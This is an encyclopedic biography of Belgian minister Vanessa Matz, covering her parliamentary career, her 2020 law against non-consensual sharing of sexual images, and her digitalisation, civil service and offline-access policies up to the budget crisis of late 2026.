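# Vanessa Matz: from cdH parliamentarian to Belgian federal minister for digitalisation

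## Law degree, local office and the Senate, 1973–2014

Vanessa Matz, born in Liège on 12 August 1973, is a Belgian politician from the French-speaking centrist party Les Engagés. She has been a federal minister since 3 February 2025, and her portfolio includes digitalisation, the civil service, public enterprises and science policy. Before that, she spent almost seventeen years in the federal parliament, first as a senator and then in the Chamber of Representatives, where she worked on a 2020 law against spreading intimate images without consent.

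### The federal parliament and its parties

Belgium's federal parliament has two chambers. Voters elect all 150 members of the Chamber of Representatives, which passes most federal laws and can bring down the government.

The Senate that Matz entered in 2008 had 71 ordinary members, plus the king's three children, who sat by right. According to *Le nouveau Sénat* (1997), a short guide to the system, voters elected 40 of the 71. The councils of the French, Flemish and German-speaking communities sent another 21 from among their own members. The last ten were co-opted, meaning that their fellow senators chose them. Voters filled the 40 elected seats through two colleges, a French-speaking one with 15 seats and a Dutch-speaking one with 25, always on the same day as the vote for the Chamber.

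This older Senate still made law. It adopted 111 bills in the parliamentary year 2011–12, according to the Belgian Senate's *Rapport annuel 2011-2012* (2012), including a senators' bill to ban advertising for cosmetic medical procedures. A state reform that took effect with the May 2014 election ended direct election to the Senate, cut it to 60 members and reduced its powers. The government in which Matz now serves wants to abolish the Senate, though this was still only a plan in April 2026. The five coalition parties agreed in June 2025 that the Chamber would take over the Senate's functions, and the parliamentary procedure began that September, according to the Brussels research centre CRISP (2026).

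Hardly any Belgian party competes in the whole country. French speakers vote for French-speaking parties and Flemings for Flemish ones, and even parties with the same ideology have separate leaders and make separate choices. In the government crisis of spring 2010, for example, the prime minister needed a replacement for the Flemish liberals of Open VLD and could have turned to the Flemish Socialists, but their president, Caroline Gennez, refused. The French-speaking Socialists had their own president, Elio Di Rupo, as the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Élections parlementaires Belgique* (2010) describes. An early election followed on 13 June.

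Matz's party went through the same division by language. It began as the French-speaking Christian social party, the PSC, whose Flemish counterpart was the CVP. The election tables in *Manuel biographique 1969-2019*, the Chamber's biographical handbook (Goossens and Verleden, 2023), list the PSC and CVP as a single parliamentary group until the election of 1985 and as two groups from then on. They also show the PSC falling from 8.0% of the national vote and 20 of 212 seats in 1985 to 5.9% and 10 of 150 seats in 1999. In 2002 it dropped the word "Christian" and became the Centre démocrate humaniste, or cdH. It did not recover quickly under the new name, winning 5.5% of the vote and eight seats in 2003, then 6.1% of the vote in 2007. (These are shares of the whole Belgian vote. The party seeks only French-speaking voters, and its share among them is a good deal higher.) Since 2022 the party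 has called itself Les Engagés, roughly "the committed". Matz has reportedly been a member since 1991, in which case she has belonged to it under all three names.

Article 50 of the constitution also explains a good part of Matz's career. A member of parliament who joins the federal government stops sitting for as long as the government post lasts, and a substitute takes over the seat, so that the people who supervise the government are not also in it. For example, the Belgian Senate's *Biografisch handboek 2007* (2010) records that Etienne Schouppe, a Flemish Christian Democrat, left the Senate on 20 March 2008 to become a secretary of state. On the same day, the cdH politician Joëlle Milquet became deputy prime minister and minister of employment, and Georges Dallemagne took her seat in the Chamber. When Matz became a minister in 2025, her substitute, Simon Dethier, took her seat.

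### Aywaille and the law degree

Matz's first elected office was in Aywaille, a municipality of about 11,000 people in the province of Liège. She won a council seat there in the municipal elections of 9 October 1994, at 21, while still a law student. The Belgian Senate's handbook sheet on her (2008) gives 1994 as the start of this mandate, while Goossens and Verleden give 1995, most likely because one date refers to the election and the other to the start of the new council's term. She stayed on the council until 3 December 2018.

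She also became an alderman, a member of the small executive that runs a Belgian municipality together with the mayor. The Belgian Senate dates the appointment to 1997, while Goossens and Verleden date it to 14 January 1998. An exact date is usually more reliable than a year alone, but no other evidence settles which is right. vLex's *Vanessa Matz*, a campaign profile from 2004, lists her responsibilities as the environment, urban planning and municipal information. She held the post until 2 December 2012, so she was both an alderman and a senator for more than four years.

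Matz received her law degree, a *licence* (then the full university degree in law), from the University of Liège in 1996. Some online biographies also give her occupation as "lawyer", but there is little support for this. The best evidence available is the Senate's handbook, in which, according to its foreword, the senators introduce themselves. Armand De Decker, then president of the Senate, lists *Avocat* (a practising member of the bar) directly under his law degree. Matz lists only her former job as political director of the cdH under hers, in both the 2008 and 2010 versions. The 2004 profile also describes her as a law graduate.

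Between Matz's law degree in 1996 and her first dated party post in 2004, her only recorded work is as an alderman and, for three years, as a parliamentary assistant. She could have practised as a lawyer for some of the remaining time, but no source records it. The evidence supports only that she trained in law.

### Assistant to Milquet and candidate for Europe

Matz spent the three years in parliament as parliamentary assistant to Joëlle Milquet, who was president of the cdH by 2004, though the exact years are not on record. According to the profile on vLex, Matz also stood for the national parliament in 1995 and 2003, for the regional parliament in 1999, and in municipal elections in 1996 and 2001. The national and regional dates match actual elections, but Belgium held its municipal elections in 1994 and 2000. The 2001 date may be the year the new council took office. The 1996 date has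 no such explanation and is wrong, since Matz was already on the council by then.

In 2004 she stood for the European Parliament for the first time, in fourth place on a list of nine, but was not elected. The cdH, then in opposition in Belgium, had held only one seat in the outgoing parliament, so she had little chance of winning from fourth place.

The fullest statement of her early political views comes from this campaign. She wanted to convince voters in her region, she said, that Europe was not "a distant and abstract ivory castle" but something that affected their daily lives. She said Europe intervened in almost 70% of national legislation. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as European influence, and hers is best read as a campaign figure. She conceded that Europe sometimes disappointed people, and mentioned its divisions over the war in Iraq and its handling of scandals.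 She called for more information and debate so that citizens would know what was at stake in European decisions and have a real chance to influence them.

On policy, she placed herself to the left of the free-market centre. She wanted a Union with its own social, environmental, fiscal and security policies, not "a Europe of markets" or one driven only by capital. Her most concrete demand was that qualified majority voting become the norm for social policy, above all for social security, gender equality and the fight against exclusion. This would allow a large enough group of countries to pass measures that a single government could block under unanimity. The demand was especially ambitious for social security, because other countries could have outvoted Belgium on part of its own welfare state.

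She campaigned locally, touring the markets of Verviers, Spa, Aubel and other towns in the province, and most enjoyed speaking in schools.

After the election she moved into the party's organisation. From 2004 to 2006 she was political secretary of the cdH group in the Walloon Parliament, the regional assembly of southern Belgium, and in 2006 and 2007 she was political director of the whole party. In 2007–08 she was chief of staff to a minister of employment, whom the Belgian Senate does not name. Matz must have started the job under someone other than Milquet, who became employment minister only on 20 March 2008, three weeks before Matz became a senator.

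### Six years in the Senate, on two kinds of seat

Matz entered the Senate as a co-opted senator on 10 April 2008, according to both the Belgian Senate and Goossens and Verleden. She filled the vacancy left by Dallemagne, a co-opted senator for the cdH, who had taken the place in the Chamber that opened when Milquet, Matz's former employer, became a minister.

MDWiki's *Vanessa Matz*, a copy of an old encyclopedia article, gives a different date, 12 July 2007, and says she won election to the Senate that year. Both claims are wrong. BRF's *Frankophone cdH stellt offizielle Senatsliste vor*, a report by the German-language broadcaster, lists the constitutional lawyer Francis Delpérée first and the former television journalist Anne Delvaux second among the cdH's Senate candidates for the June 2007 election. The party won two directly elected seats, which went to Delpérée and Delvaux. The mistaken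 date probably comes from the Senate's calendar, since the Senate chose its president and some of its co-opted members on 12 July 2007. The loose-leaf handbook also supports the later date. Its sheets on her neighbours in the alphabet are dated 14 February 2008, while hers is dated 15 April, five days after she took her seat.

On 16 July 2009 Matz moved from her co-opted Senate seat to a directly elected one, which Delvaux had given up. Such a seat passes to a substitute from the same party's list, so Matz was presumably among the cdH's substitutes in 2007. The Belgian Senate lists her from that date as a senator "directly elected by the French electoral college", and the European Democratic Party, a European federation of centrist parties, accordingly describes her as a directly elected senator from 2009 to 2014. The phrase refers to the type of seat, not to how or when she obtained it,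 as Belgium held regional and European elections in 2009 but none for the Senate. Another cdH politician, Jean-Paul Procureur, took over her co-opted seat that October.

Goossens and Verleden record her time in the elected category as one unbroken period from July 2009 to 25 May 2014. It therefore runs straight through the early election of June 2010, after which she kept a seat of the same type. (The old encyclopedia article has her leaving the Senate in June 2011, which no parliamentary record supports.)

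In April 2008 Matz joined the committee on justice and the committee on finance and economic affairs. She had campaigned on explaining Europe to voters, and by January 2010 she chaired the federal advisory committee on European affairs. She was also vice-chair of the committee on the interior and administrative affairs.

Her legislative record in the Senate is thinner. The handbook lists the bills by each senator that became law, and in January 2010, after 21 months in the Senate, Matz had none. That was not unusual for a newcomer. The Green senator Freya Piryns, who had sat since June 2007, also had none, although the Flemish Christian Democrat Els Schelfhout, who had arrived in July 2007, already had two. The list omits proposals that failed or were still pending, so it is a poor measure of effort.

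The 2014 reform abolished the kind of Senate seat she held, so she had to move to the Chamber to stay in federal politics by direct election. She won a seat there for the province of Liège on 25 May 2014.

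## Work in the Chamber of Representatives, 2014–2025

Matz represented Liège in the Chamber from May 2014 until she became a minister in February 2025, and worked mainly on home affairs and justice. Her party, the cdH, was in the caretaker government when she arrived, but it went into opposition when a new coalition took over in October 2014 and did not return to federal government until February 2025. It held nine of the 150 seats after the 2014 election and five after the May 2019 election.

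Any member can table a bill, but an opposition member needs other parties' votes to pass one. After 2019, the cdH also had no voting seat on the justice committee, as Laurence Zanchetta's report for that committee, *Rapport de la première lecture* (2020), shows. Matz could speak and propose amendments there, but she could not vote, even on her own bill.

She nevertheless got a law passed on the sharing of sexual images without consent, helped by the timing. After the 2019 election, the parties took sixteen months to form a majority government. In the meantime, the French-speaking liberals (MR), the Flemish liberals (Open Vld) and the Flemish Christian Democrats (CD&V) governed as a minority. They had only four of the justice committee's 17 votes, so they could not block a bill that the other parties wanted.

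### The proposal on "revenge porn"

Matz signed her *Proposition de loi modifiant le Code pénal, visant à combattre le "revenge porn"* (file 55 0101) on 24 June 2019, a month after the election. It adapted the text of two bills from the previous parliament and defined revenge porn as the public distribution of sexually explicit content, out of malice or revenge, without the consent of the people shown. She wrote that women were the victims in nearly 90% of cases.

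Belgium already punished such sharing under a law of 1 February 2016 on voyeurism, but Matz objected that the law took no account of malicious intent and set no specific penalty for internet companies that refused to remove images. A court might convict such a company as an accomplice or order it to pay damages, but she thought this far from certain. Many victims were also young and could not afford to go to court.

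Her point about malice was the weakest of these, since a law that does not require malice is easier to enforce. Her argument about removal was much stronger, because a conviction months later does little to help someone whose pictures are still circulating.

The bill would have added a fine of €500 to €1,000 for acting out of revenge or malice, and one of up to €5,000 for ignoring an order to remove images. It would also have let the Observatoire des droits de l'Internet, a body created by royal decree in 2001, sue over these offences. In urgent cases, a judge would have had 48 hours to check a request and the website 24 hours to comply. The judge could then have given network operators another 48 hours to block the address, so images could have stayed online for five days even if everyone met the deadlines.

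### From revenge to consent

The justice committee took up the bill in October 2019. John Crombez, a Flemish Socialist, supported the idea but doubted it would work fast enough, citing a case in which removal had taken five weeks. Katja Gabriëls of Open Vld and Sophie De Wit of the Flemish nationalist N-VA feared that revenge would be hard to prove, and Matz accepted at this stage that proof of it would be required.

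She had already considered other ways to get images removed. She said French police could order the removal of child sexual abuse images and terrorist propaganda without going to a judge. She rejected this approach because she wanted judicial control, and because police sometimes leave a site open to trace the network behind it. She said English-speaking countries negotiated with the platforms instead, but she thought Belgium was too small for that and did not want victims to depend on the companies' goodwill.

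A hearing on 3 December 2019 changed the bill considerably. Catherine Van De Heyning, a professor at the University of Antwerp, told the committee that revenge explained only a limited number of cases. She wanted the law to focus on the victim's consent rather than the offender's motive, and suggested a new title to match. She also proposed a heavier penalty for people who shared images for money. The lawyer Maxim Töller warned that every extra condition about intent would make the offence harder to prove. He favoured large fines because, in his view, nobody would go to prison for revenge porn.

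Matz took up much of this advice. Her *Amendements* of January 2020 replaced "revenge" in the title with "non-consensual distribution of sexual images", because she considered revenge too narrow and too difficult to prove. Malice or a profit motive would now increase the penalty. She cut the time for removal to six hours after delivery of a court order. She also replaced the Observatoire, which lacked the legal personality needed to sue, with the Institut pour l'égalité des femmes et des hommes, the federal gender equality body.

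On 10 February 2020 she tabled a "global" amendment that rewrote the whole bill. The accompanying change of title, in Matz, Crombez and colleagues' *Amendements* (2020), has nine signatures from seven parties, including MR and CD&V, two of the three governing parties. She had no vote herself, but this broad support made up for that. The justice minister's office had suggested some of the provisions.

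At the first reading, on 18 February, nobody voted against any article. The articles on the offence passed with eight votes in favour and six abstentions, and the article on court-ordered removal passed with seven in favour and seven abstentions.

Khalil Aouasti, a French-speaking Socialist, asked for a second reading, and the committee requested advice from the Chamber's Legal Service. The service found a serious flaw in the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Articles adoptés en première lecture* (2020), which ruled out valid consent only for children under 16. This implied that a 16-year-old could agree to the distribution of sexual images, although the law on child sexual abuse images protected everyone under 18. Matz and Sophie Rohonyi, of the small French-speaking party DéFI, extended the rule to all minors.

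The committee approved the bill on 10 March by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions, according to Aouasti's *Rapport de la deuxième lecture* (2020). Both abstentions came from the far-right Vlaams Belang. The Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Texte adopté par la séance plénière* (2020) shows that the full Chamber adopted the committee's text unchanged on 16 April.

### What the law punishes

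The law of 4 May 2020 took effect by 1 July of that year. The *Loi visant à combattre la diffusion non consensuelle d'images et d'enregistrements* (2020), published in the official gazette, the Moniteur belge, makes it a crime to show or distribute images or recordings of a person who is naked or engaged in explicit sexual activity, without that person's consent or knowledge. It applies even if the person agreed to the images being made. The offence is complete as soon as someone starts to carry out the act.

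A prosecutor does not have to prove that the offender wanted to cause harm. Malice or a profit motive only increases the penalty. When the victim is an adult, either one doubles the minimum prison sentence and adds a fine, but the maximum remains five years.

| Conduct | Penalty under the 2020 law |
|---|---|
| Sharing images of an adult without consent | Six months to five years in prison |
| The same, with malice or for profit | One to five years in prison and a fine of €200 to €10,000 |
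| Sharing images of a minor aged 16 or over | Five to ten years in prison, plus the same fine if malicious or for profit |
| Sharing images of a child under 16 | Ten to fifteen years in prison, plus the same fine if malicious or for profit |
| Refusing to help carry out a removal order | A fine of €200 to €15,000 |

A public prosecutor can order images taken down, or the person in the images can ask the president of the court of first instance to do so. The judge can act without first hearing the other side. The law presumes that the case is urgent enough for this, and that the victim did not consent, unless someone proves otherwise. The judge can direct the order at the person who shared the images or at an intermediary, such as a hosting company or network operator. The recipient must remove the images or make them inaccessible immediately, and within six hours at the latest.

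Those six hours start when the order is formally delivered, not when the victim complains, so the victim's total wait also depends on how quickly they find help and the judge decides.

### Objections in committee

De Wit was the most persistent critic, although she supported the bill's aims and voted for it at the second reading. She objected mainly to the presumption that the victim had not consented. She argued that it reversed the burden of proof and that a company such as Facebook or the Belgian operator Proximus could hardly know whether a stranger had consented. She also feared that prosecutors would reuse a civil judge's finding in a criminal case, weakening the presumption of innocence.

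Matz replied that she had deliberately reversed the burden of proof because victims find it very hard to prove that they did not consent. The presumption applied only to the civil procedure for removal, and someone who had received permission could prove it with, for example, a text message. She added that many victims wanted the images gone and had no interest in a conviction. Her answer holds up fairly well. A removal order rests on a presumption, and a judge may issue it without hearing the other side, so it is poor evidence of what happened and a criminal court has little reason to rely on it.

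She was less convincing on European law. The telecommunications minister believed that a directive on rules for online services required Belgium to notify the European Commission of the bill and wait three months before adopting it. Matz said the directive did not apply, citing an exception for measures that protect people when they use products. That exception does not easily cover a duty to remove images from the internet.

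Philippe Pivin of MR passed on a warning from an association of online service providers that they could not meet a shorter deadline. Matz answered that individual operators had told the committee otherwise, and that they only had to hide the images from the public, not delete them. She also pointed out that content from foreign websites reaches Belgian users through Belgian operators. Blocking by these operators works best against sites that exist mainly to share such material, because a network operator usually cannot block one picture on a large platform without blocking the whole service.

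De Wit also asked whether people could withdraw their consent. Matz said they could before distribution, but withdrawing it afterwards made little sense because the law concerned consent to distribution. On this reading, the offence does not protect someone who agrees to distribution and later regrets it.

Much of the remaining criticism concerned drafting. Stefaan Van Hecke, a Flemish Green, wanted to separate image sharing from voyeurism, while De Wit wanted all the rules on image sharing in one article. Matz kept the basic offence with voyeurism, because she thought the two had the same basis, and put the version involving malice or profit in its own article. The Legal Service then found that this arrangement would prevent judges from fining people who shared images of minors for profit. Matz and Rohonyi added a paragraph to fix this, and it passed by seven votes with six abstentions.

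Töller had made a more fundamental objection at the hearing, arguing that revenge porn was a form of harassment and that it was wrong to treat everyone who passed on a video as a sexual predator. Under the 2016 law, someone who reshared a clip of a child under 16 already risked ten to fifteen years in prison and a ban on working for the state. The 2020 law kept those prison terms.

### The offence after 2020

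A law of 21 March 2022 rewrote Belgium's sexual offences but kept the offence of non-consensual sharing. It gave the offence its own article, 417/9 of the Criminal Code, separate from voyeurism, as Van Hecke had wanted. Sharing with malice or for profit remained in a separate article, as Matz had wanted. Contrary to Töller's view, the law left the offence among the sexual crimes.

The 2020 law also allows the equality institute to sue if the victim or the victim's heirs agree. The institute appears to have been the complainant in a case before the Tribunal de première instance de Liège (2024) about a group of websites and their chats, where users posted sexual photos and videos with the victims' contact details or other identifying information. The institute suspected that one person ran all the sites, and said that the operator also posted sexual content. A law limited to revenge would fit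 such a case badly, because the operator of a site may not know the victims.

The focus on consent may also help with AI-generated images. In its guidance, the Institut pour l'égalité des femmes et des hommes treats any distribution of "deepnudes", fake nude images of real people, as non-consensual sharing, and making them as punishable voyeurism. This extends the original idea considerably, since the committee had mostly discussed real images taken within a relationship. However, this is the institute's interpretation, and courts could decide otherwise.

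### President of the Les Engagés group

In the June 2024 election, Les Engagés, as the cdH now called itself, rose from five seats to 14. In July, Matz became president of its group in the Chamber. Group presidents lead their party's members and take part in the conference that plans the Chamber's work. She held the post for about seven months, while her party negotiated its entry into the new federal government, and left it when she became a minister.

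## The ministry since February 2025: powers, reforms and disputes

Matz joined the federal government on 3 February 2025, when Bart De Wever and 14 ministers took the oath before King Philippe. Her party, Les Engagés, received three posts. Maxime Prévot became deputy prime minister and foreign minister, and Jean-Luc Crucke took mobility and climate. Of the three, only Prévot sits in the core cabinet, where the prime minister and his deputies settle the most sensitive decisions.

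### What the portfolio covers

*Création de l'Agence fédérale digitale* (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre, 2026) gives Matz's official French title as minister of *l'Action et de la Modernisation publiques* (public action and modernisation). She is in charge of public enterprises, the civil service, state property management, digital affairs and science policy.

Sources differ on the last item. FPS Economy's *Our ministers* (2025), an official English list, gives it as "the Federal Scientific Institutions", the state's own museums and research institutes, which is a narrower responsibility than science policy. Thiébaut's (2025) committee report, *Exposé d'orientation politique*, has the narrower version on its cover and the broader one on its first page of text.

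*Who's in Belgium's new Federal Government?* (The Brussels Times, 2025) listed "Artificial Intelligence and Privacy" under her name, but not science. Her official title mentions neither AI nor privacy. This doesn't settle who handles them, because the title also omits telecommunications and post, and Matz presented a policy note on both to the Chamber for 2026. AI clearly falls to her as part of digital affairs.

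Matz is not the first member of a Belgian federal government to be responsible for digitalisation, though some press reports call her the country's first minister for it. Mathieu Michel of MR, who succeeded Philippe De Backer, was secretary of state for digitisation from October 2020 until she took over. Michel was also responsible for state buildings, which passed to Matz, and for administrative simplification, which went to the budget minister, Vincent Van Peteghem. A secretary of state ranks below a minister, and De Wever's government has no secretaries of state. The press description is accurate only in that Matz has a higher rank than Michel had and a much broader portfolio.

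### The call for a quota of women

Soon after taking office, Matz criticised the make-up of the new government, which had four women and 11 men, with no women in the core cabinet. According to The Brussels Times' *New female minister in favour of women quotas in Federal Government*, she called this "not normal" on BelRTL radio and said that the parties had not done their job. She argued that Belgium already imposed quotas on bodies such as local authorities, so the Council of Ministers should have one too. In her view, a rule had to force the change before it could happen naturally.

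Mathieu Bihet, the new energy minister from MR, replied that his party had "done its bit" by appointing women as ministers in the French-speaking regional and community governments and by supplying Belgium's first female prime minister, Sophie Wilmès. He called the all-male core cabinet a "coincidence" and saw an advantage in it, because its members had been closest to the coalition negotiations.

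Bihet's second point mostly shifts the problem to the choice of negotiators, which the parties also make. But Matz's complaint also applies to her own party, Les Engagés, which named one woman among its three ministers and gave its seat in the core cabinet to a man.

Since 2002 the constitution has required only that a government include both sexes, so a single woman is enough. The governments of Wallonia and the French-speaking community must reserve at least a third of their posts for each sex, and the Greens proposed extending this rule to every government in the country. De Wever's 15-member cabinet had four women and would have needed five under that rule.

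### The Federal Digital Agency

Matz's largest digital project is an agency to coordinate the federal government's IT. She described the problem to a Chamber committee in February 2026 (Delcourt, 2026, *Avis sur la section 06*). Each federal ministry has its own IT department and runs its digital projects largely by itself, despite two earlier reform programmes, Copernic and Optifed. The state therefore pays several times for similar technology, its systems exchange data poorly, and citizens face disjointed services.

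On 10 July 2026 the cabinet approved the agency's general direction. It will sit inside BOSA, the federal service that already runs the government's shared digital, personnel and budget services. Two bodies will govern it, a Digital Strategic Board and a Digital Strategic Office. Its work will have seven parts:

- governance, strategy and steering
- a shared digital foundation
- digital components
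- cybersecurity
- bringing IT jobs in-house
- data
- innovation and artificial intelligence

The plan had changed since February, when Matz listed six parts. The February list had no separate heading for AI, and it included IT consultancy, whereas the July list has in-house staff.

The agency is still at an early stage. The cabinet told Matz to begin a first phase, which covers the two governing bodies and the common digital foundation. She must also draw up an implementation plan, a detailed organisation chart, a funding model and an estimate of the staff and money later phases will need. The cabinet had a cost-benefit analysis but has yet to decide how to pay for most of the project.

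Matz said better IT coordination could save the state around €100 million, according to Telecompaper's *Belgian govt approves new federal digital agency*. Such savings usually arrive late because the old systems must keep running while the new ones are built, so the figure is best treated as a target.

The N-VA, the prime minister's party, supports centralisation but had doubts about the details. Wim Van der Donckt asked how the agency would relate to BOSA's existing directorate for simplification and digitalisation. His colleague Michael Freilich noted that Matz's plans were ambitious while her budgets hardly differed from those of earlier years, according to *Avis sur la section 06* (2026), by the French-speaking Socialist MP Patrick Prévot. Freilich also feared that a Belgian cloud strategy would add to a patchwork of national systems, and wanted Belgium to join European projects or lead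 them.

Van der Donckt's question is probably the most important one. The cabinet promised to leave ministries responsible for their core tasks and policies, and the earlier reforms left their IT largely separate. The July announcement leaves open whether the Digital Strategic Board can make a reluctant ministry adopt a shared system. Without that power, the agency may become one more IT service alongside the others.

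Bringing work in-house also requires staff, whom the government struggles to hire. In 2025 it opened 30 IT posts, 15 for each language group, to candidates with no relevant diploma or experience. In Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Commission de l'Intérieur* (2025), the record of a committee meeting on 1 July, Matz said normal recruitment had for years failed to produce enough IT staff because private companies often offered better terms. Training cost €8,344 per person, and anyone who left early would have to repay part of it. Van der Donckt, who preferred to retrain existing civil servants, objected that the government risked becoming a "second-chance machine". The scheme is a cheap experiment, but 30 trainees will not replace many consultants.

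### MyGov.be and the digital identity card

The government launched the MyGov.be app in May 2024, under Michel. People can use it to receive official notifications and request documents such as birth and marriage certificates. It had 503,751 installations when Matz presented her plans for it, according to The Brussels Times' *Modernisation minister wants digital identity cards by next year* (2025). That is modest for a country of almost 12 million people, and some who installed it may rarely open it.

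Matz wants the app to hold all the official documents a person needs. The main addition, which she promised for 2026, is a digital identity card with the same validity as the plastic one. It would work online, to log in to services, and offline, for example during a police check. Users could also sign documents with a qualified digital signature, which is legally equivalent to a handwritten one. Vaccination certificates and a digital driving licence were to follow.

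In July 2026 the app was still evolving towards this "digital identity wallet", in the words of SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Marché public pour la DG Simplification et Digitalisation du SPF BOSA* (2026). The contract for developing and maintaining it runs out at the end of 2026, so the cabinet agreed to a new tender in nine lots, each with a single winner, for one year with up to three one-year extensions. BOSA may have to change suppliers just as the identity card is due, and a handover in the middle of such a project often causes delays. Splitting the work into lots at least means that BOSA need not depend on a single company.

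### The right to deal with government offline

Matz wants people to be able to complete every federal procedure digitally by 2030. She has also pushed for a legal right to avoid digital channels. These goals conflict only if digital channels replace all others.

Before she became a minister, Matz was a member of the Chamber, where she proposed in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 19 juillet 2018* that every public website and app aimed at citizens should have to offer a non-digital alternative at no extra cost. Her government bill of October 2025 took up the same idea, requiring each federal administration to keep at least one offline channel (a counter, a telephone service or the post) and to help people with online procedures. BOSA would check compliance and report on it every year, according to The Brussels Times' *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says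 Minister*.

Matz summed up her aim as "modernise without excluding people". Her main evidence was that about 40% of Belgians aged 16 to 74 were digitally vulnerable. In the King Baudouin Foundation's latest figures, for 2025, the share was 39%, and 81% among people aged 75 to 89. The category is broad, and many people in it can manage some tasks online. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that the problem affects only a small group or will soon disappear.

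Critics attacked the bill from both sides. According to a timeline published by Lire et Écrire, a French-speaking adult literacy organisation, campaigners seeking to strengthen the bill met Matz's staff on 20 October 2025. They asked for at least three offline channels, as in the Brussels and Walloon regions, and for the rule to cover autonomous public companies. Her staff confirmed that the text required only one channel. An open letter the following January demanded a counter, a telephone line and a postal service in every case.

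The campaigners had a good point. An office that offers only a postal address meets a one-channel rule but is little use to someone who struggles to read and write. A telephone line alone does not help much with a form that needs explaining in person.

Freilich thought even the weaker version went too far. He argued in February 2026 that a legal right to offline procedures would create parallel systems and use up the savings from digitalisation. He preferred to train people and provide counters where necessary. His concern about cost is reasonable, because a ministry cannot close its paper process while anyone has a right to use it. But his alternative lets each administration decide when a counter is necessary, and an administration under pressure to cut spending has a strong reason to decide against one.

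The campaigners got most of what they wanted. The law parliament adopted in July 2026 guarantees access to every federal administration by telephone, at a counter and by post, "or through equivalent measures", according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium's Modernisation Minister wants to boost digital inclusion* (2026). How much the law changes will depend on which measures count as equivalent. If BOSA accepts a chatbot or a video call in place of a counter, people without digital skills will gain little.

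Matz called the law "an absolute necessity" in October 2026. She said that digital services must not impose a "double penalty" on people who were already vulnerable. She was completing a digital inclusion plan to simplify online services, make them more accessible and train more staff. An existing programme, Connectoo, had already trained 3,000 public sector workers to help people with online procedures.

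### Civil service cuts and the reorganisation

Matz is also responsible for a civil service that has to save money every year. The coalition agreement cuts spending on staff and running costs by 1.8% annually, which should save up to €578 million a year by 2029, according to figures that Van der Donckt gave the Chamber in March 2025. If the cut applies in each of the five years to 2029, these budgets will be about 9% lower than they would otherwise have been.

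Dimitri Legasse, a French-speaking Socialist, told her in July 2025 that the cuts would harm public services and help Flemish nationalists. He also recalled that she had fiercely opposed a similar redesign of the administration under an earlier government. Matz answered that the budget minister had applied the saving across the board, except for security services. She ruled out layoffs and said the reductions would often come from reassignments, natural departures and perhaps temporary contracts that were not renewed. She could not yet say what effect the cuts would have.

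She added that the number of civil servants had risen under the previous government, although it had also decided on savings. She attributed the increase to new money for security and justice, so it offers little reassurance to ministries that receive no such money.

By February 2026 she was more openly critical of parts of the policy. A cabinet decision had mentioned replacing only two of every five departing civil servants. Matz told the committee that this was premature because the government had not finished working out which tasks each ministry should keep. She also acknowledged that the 1.8% saving had left some small organisations unable to hire anyone. This supports much of Legasse's criticism, since an organisation that cannot replace the people who leave will shrink even without dismissals.

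Matz says she does not want across-the-board cuts and would rather save through reorganisation. The government plans to merge services and centralise support functions, which it expects to save €300 million by 2029. It set aside €36 million for 2026 and €14 million for 2027 to cover transition costs such as IT and moving offices. The cabinet rejected her original, more ambitious proposal and ordered an analysis of each ministry's core tasks first. The analysis began in July 2025, and the cabinet approved a plan for the reorganisation on 23 December. The annual 1.8% saving is nonetheless an across-the-board cut, and it takes effect whether or not the reorganisation is ready.

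She has also faced a dispute over religious and other symbols at work. The coalition agreement allows for a uniform or dress code after consultation with senior officials, and a leaked email showed that she had asked them about their current rules. Frank Troosters of Vlaams Belang asked whether a civil servant in a headscarf could provide a neutral service. Jeroen Bergers of the N-VA opposed conspicuous symbols in jobs with direct public contact. Matz replied that neutrality concerned what civil servants did, not how they looked, but that the government had to set an example.

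### Public enterprises, telecoms and science

In February 2026, Freilich urged Matz to protect competition in the postal sector. He wanted bnode, the group that runs the postal company bpost, to remain competitive after losing its state contract to deliver newspapers. He blamed a December 2023 law on parcel couriers' working conditions for a heavy administrative burden. That law exists to protect couriers, so loosening it would weaken their protection.

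He was also sceptical of a plan to make telecoms operators automatically give customers their lowest rate. He said it would be hard to apply where one group owned several brands, and could force companies to rethink their whole commercial strategy. He thought the market already worked well, especially since the arrival of a new operator, DIGI. But an automatic rate would mainly help customers who never compare offers, and they benefit little from a new competitor.

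Matz's main science policy project is to reform the federal scientific institutions, as part of the first phase of the wider reorganisation. Both this reform and the centralisation of support services follow her own plans as well as the coalition agreement.

### The government crisis of late 2026

All these projects now depend on a government that may not survive the year. De Wever offered his resignation on 2 November 2026 after the coalition failed to agree on a budget for 2027. The King at first withheld a decision, the Associated Press reported in *Belgian PM quits after budget talks fail* (ABC News, 2026). He declined the resignation on 6 November.

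The talks then missed a deadline the King had set. By mid-November four of the five coalition parties supported De Wever's proposal, and several of them blamed the Flemish Socialists of Vooruit for holding out. Maxime Prévot called Vooruit's refusal "detrimental to the process", according to The Brussels Times' *How PM De Wever arrived on King's doorstep without a budget agreement* (2026). Vooruit wanted larger contributions from the wealthiest and smaller cuts to healthcare and pensions.

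On 23 November De Wever gave the coalition until the end of the year to reach a deal. Without one, he said, the government would in effect be unable to govern and would cease to exist, according to The Brussels Times' *No budget deal, no government* (2026). Another meeting failed on 3 December. De Wever then announced closed-door talks that would continue until the parties agreed, an idea that Les Engagés president Yvan Verougstraete had backed. The coalition still had to find more than €10 billion in savings, according to The Brussels Times' *De Wever announces marathon budget talks in conclave* (2026).

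As of 6 December 2026, Matz remains in office. The offline-access law will stand even if the government falls, because parliament has already passed it. The Federal Digital Agency is much less secure, because its later phases need funding that the cabinet has not yet approved, and a caretaker government would find it hard to commit money to a new project.

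## Positions on artificial intelligence, privacy and online platforms

Some of the AI policy that the press linked to Matz comes from the coalition agreement, which the five governing parties reached before she took office. The best-known example is police use of facial recognition.

### Facial recognition and the police

In the agreement, the parties promised to let the security services test new technology, such as facial recognition to find convicts and suspects, "within a strict and precisely defined legal framework". They also wanted to change the law on cameras to allow more "smart" surveillance. In *Belgium to harness AI to find criminals with first dedicated minister*, Cynthia Kroet reported these plans together with Matz's appointment, which made them look like Matz's own.

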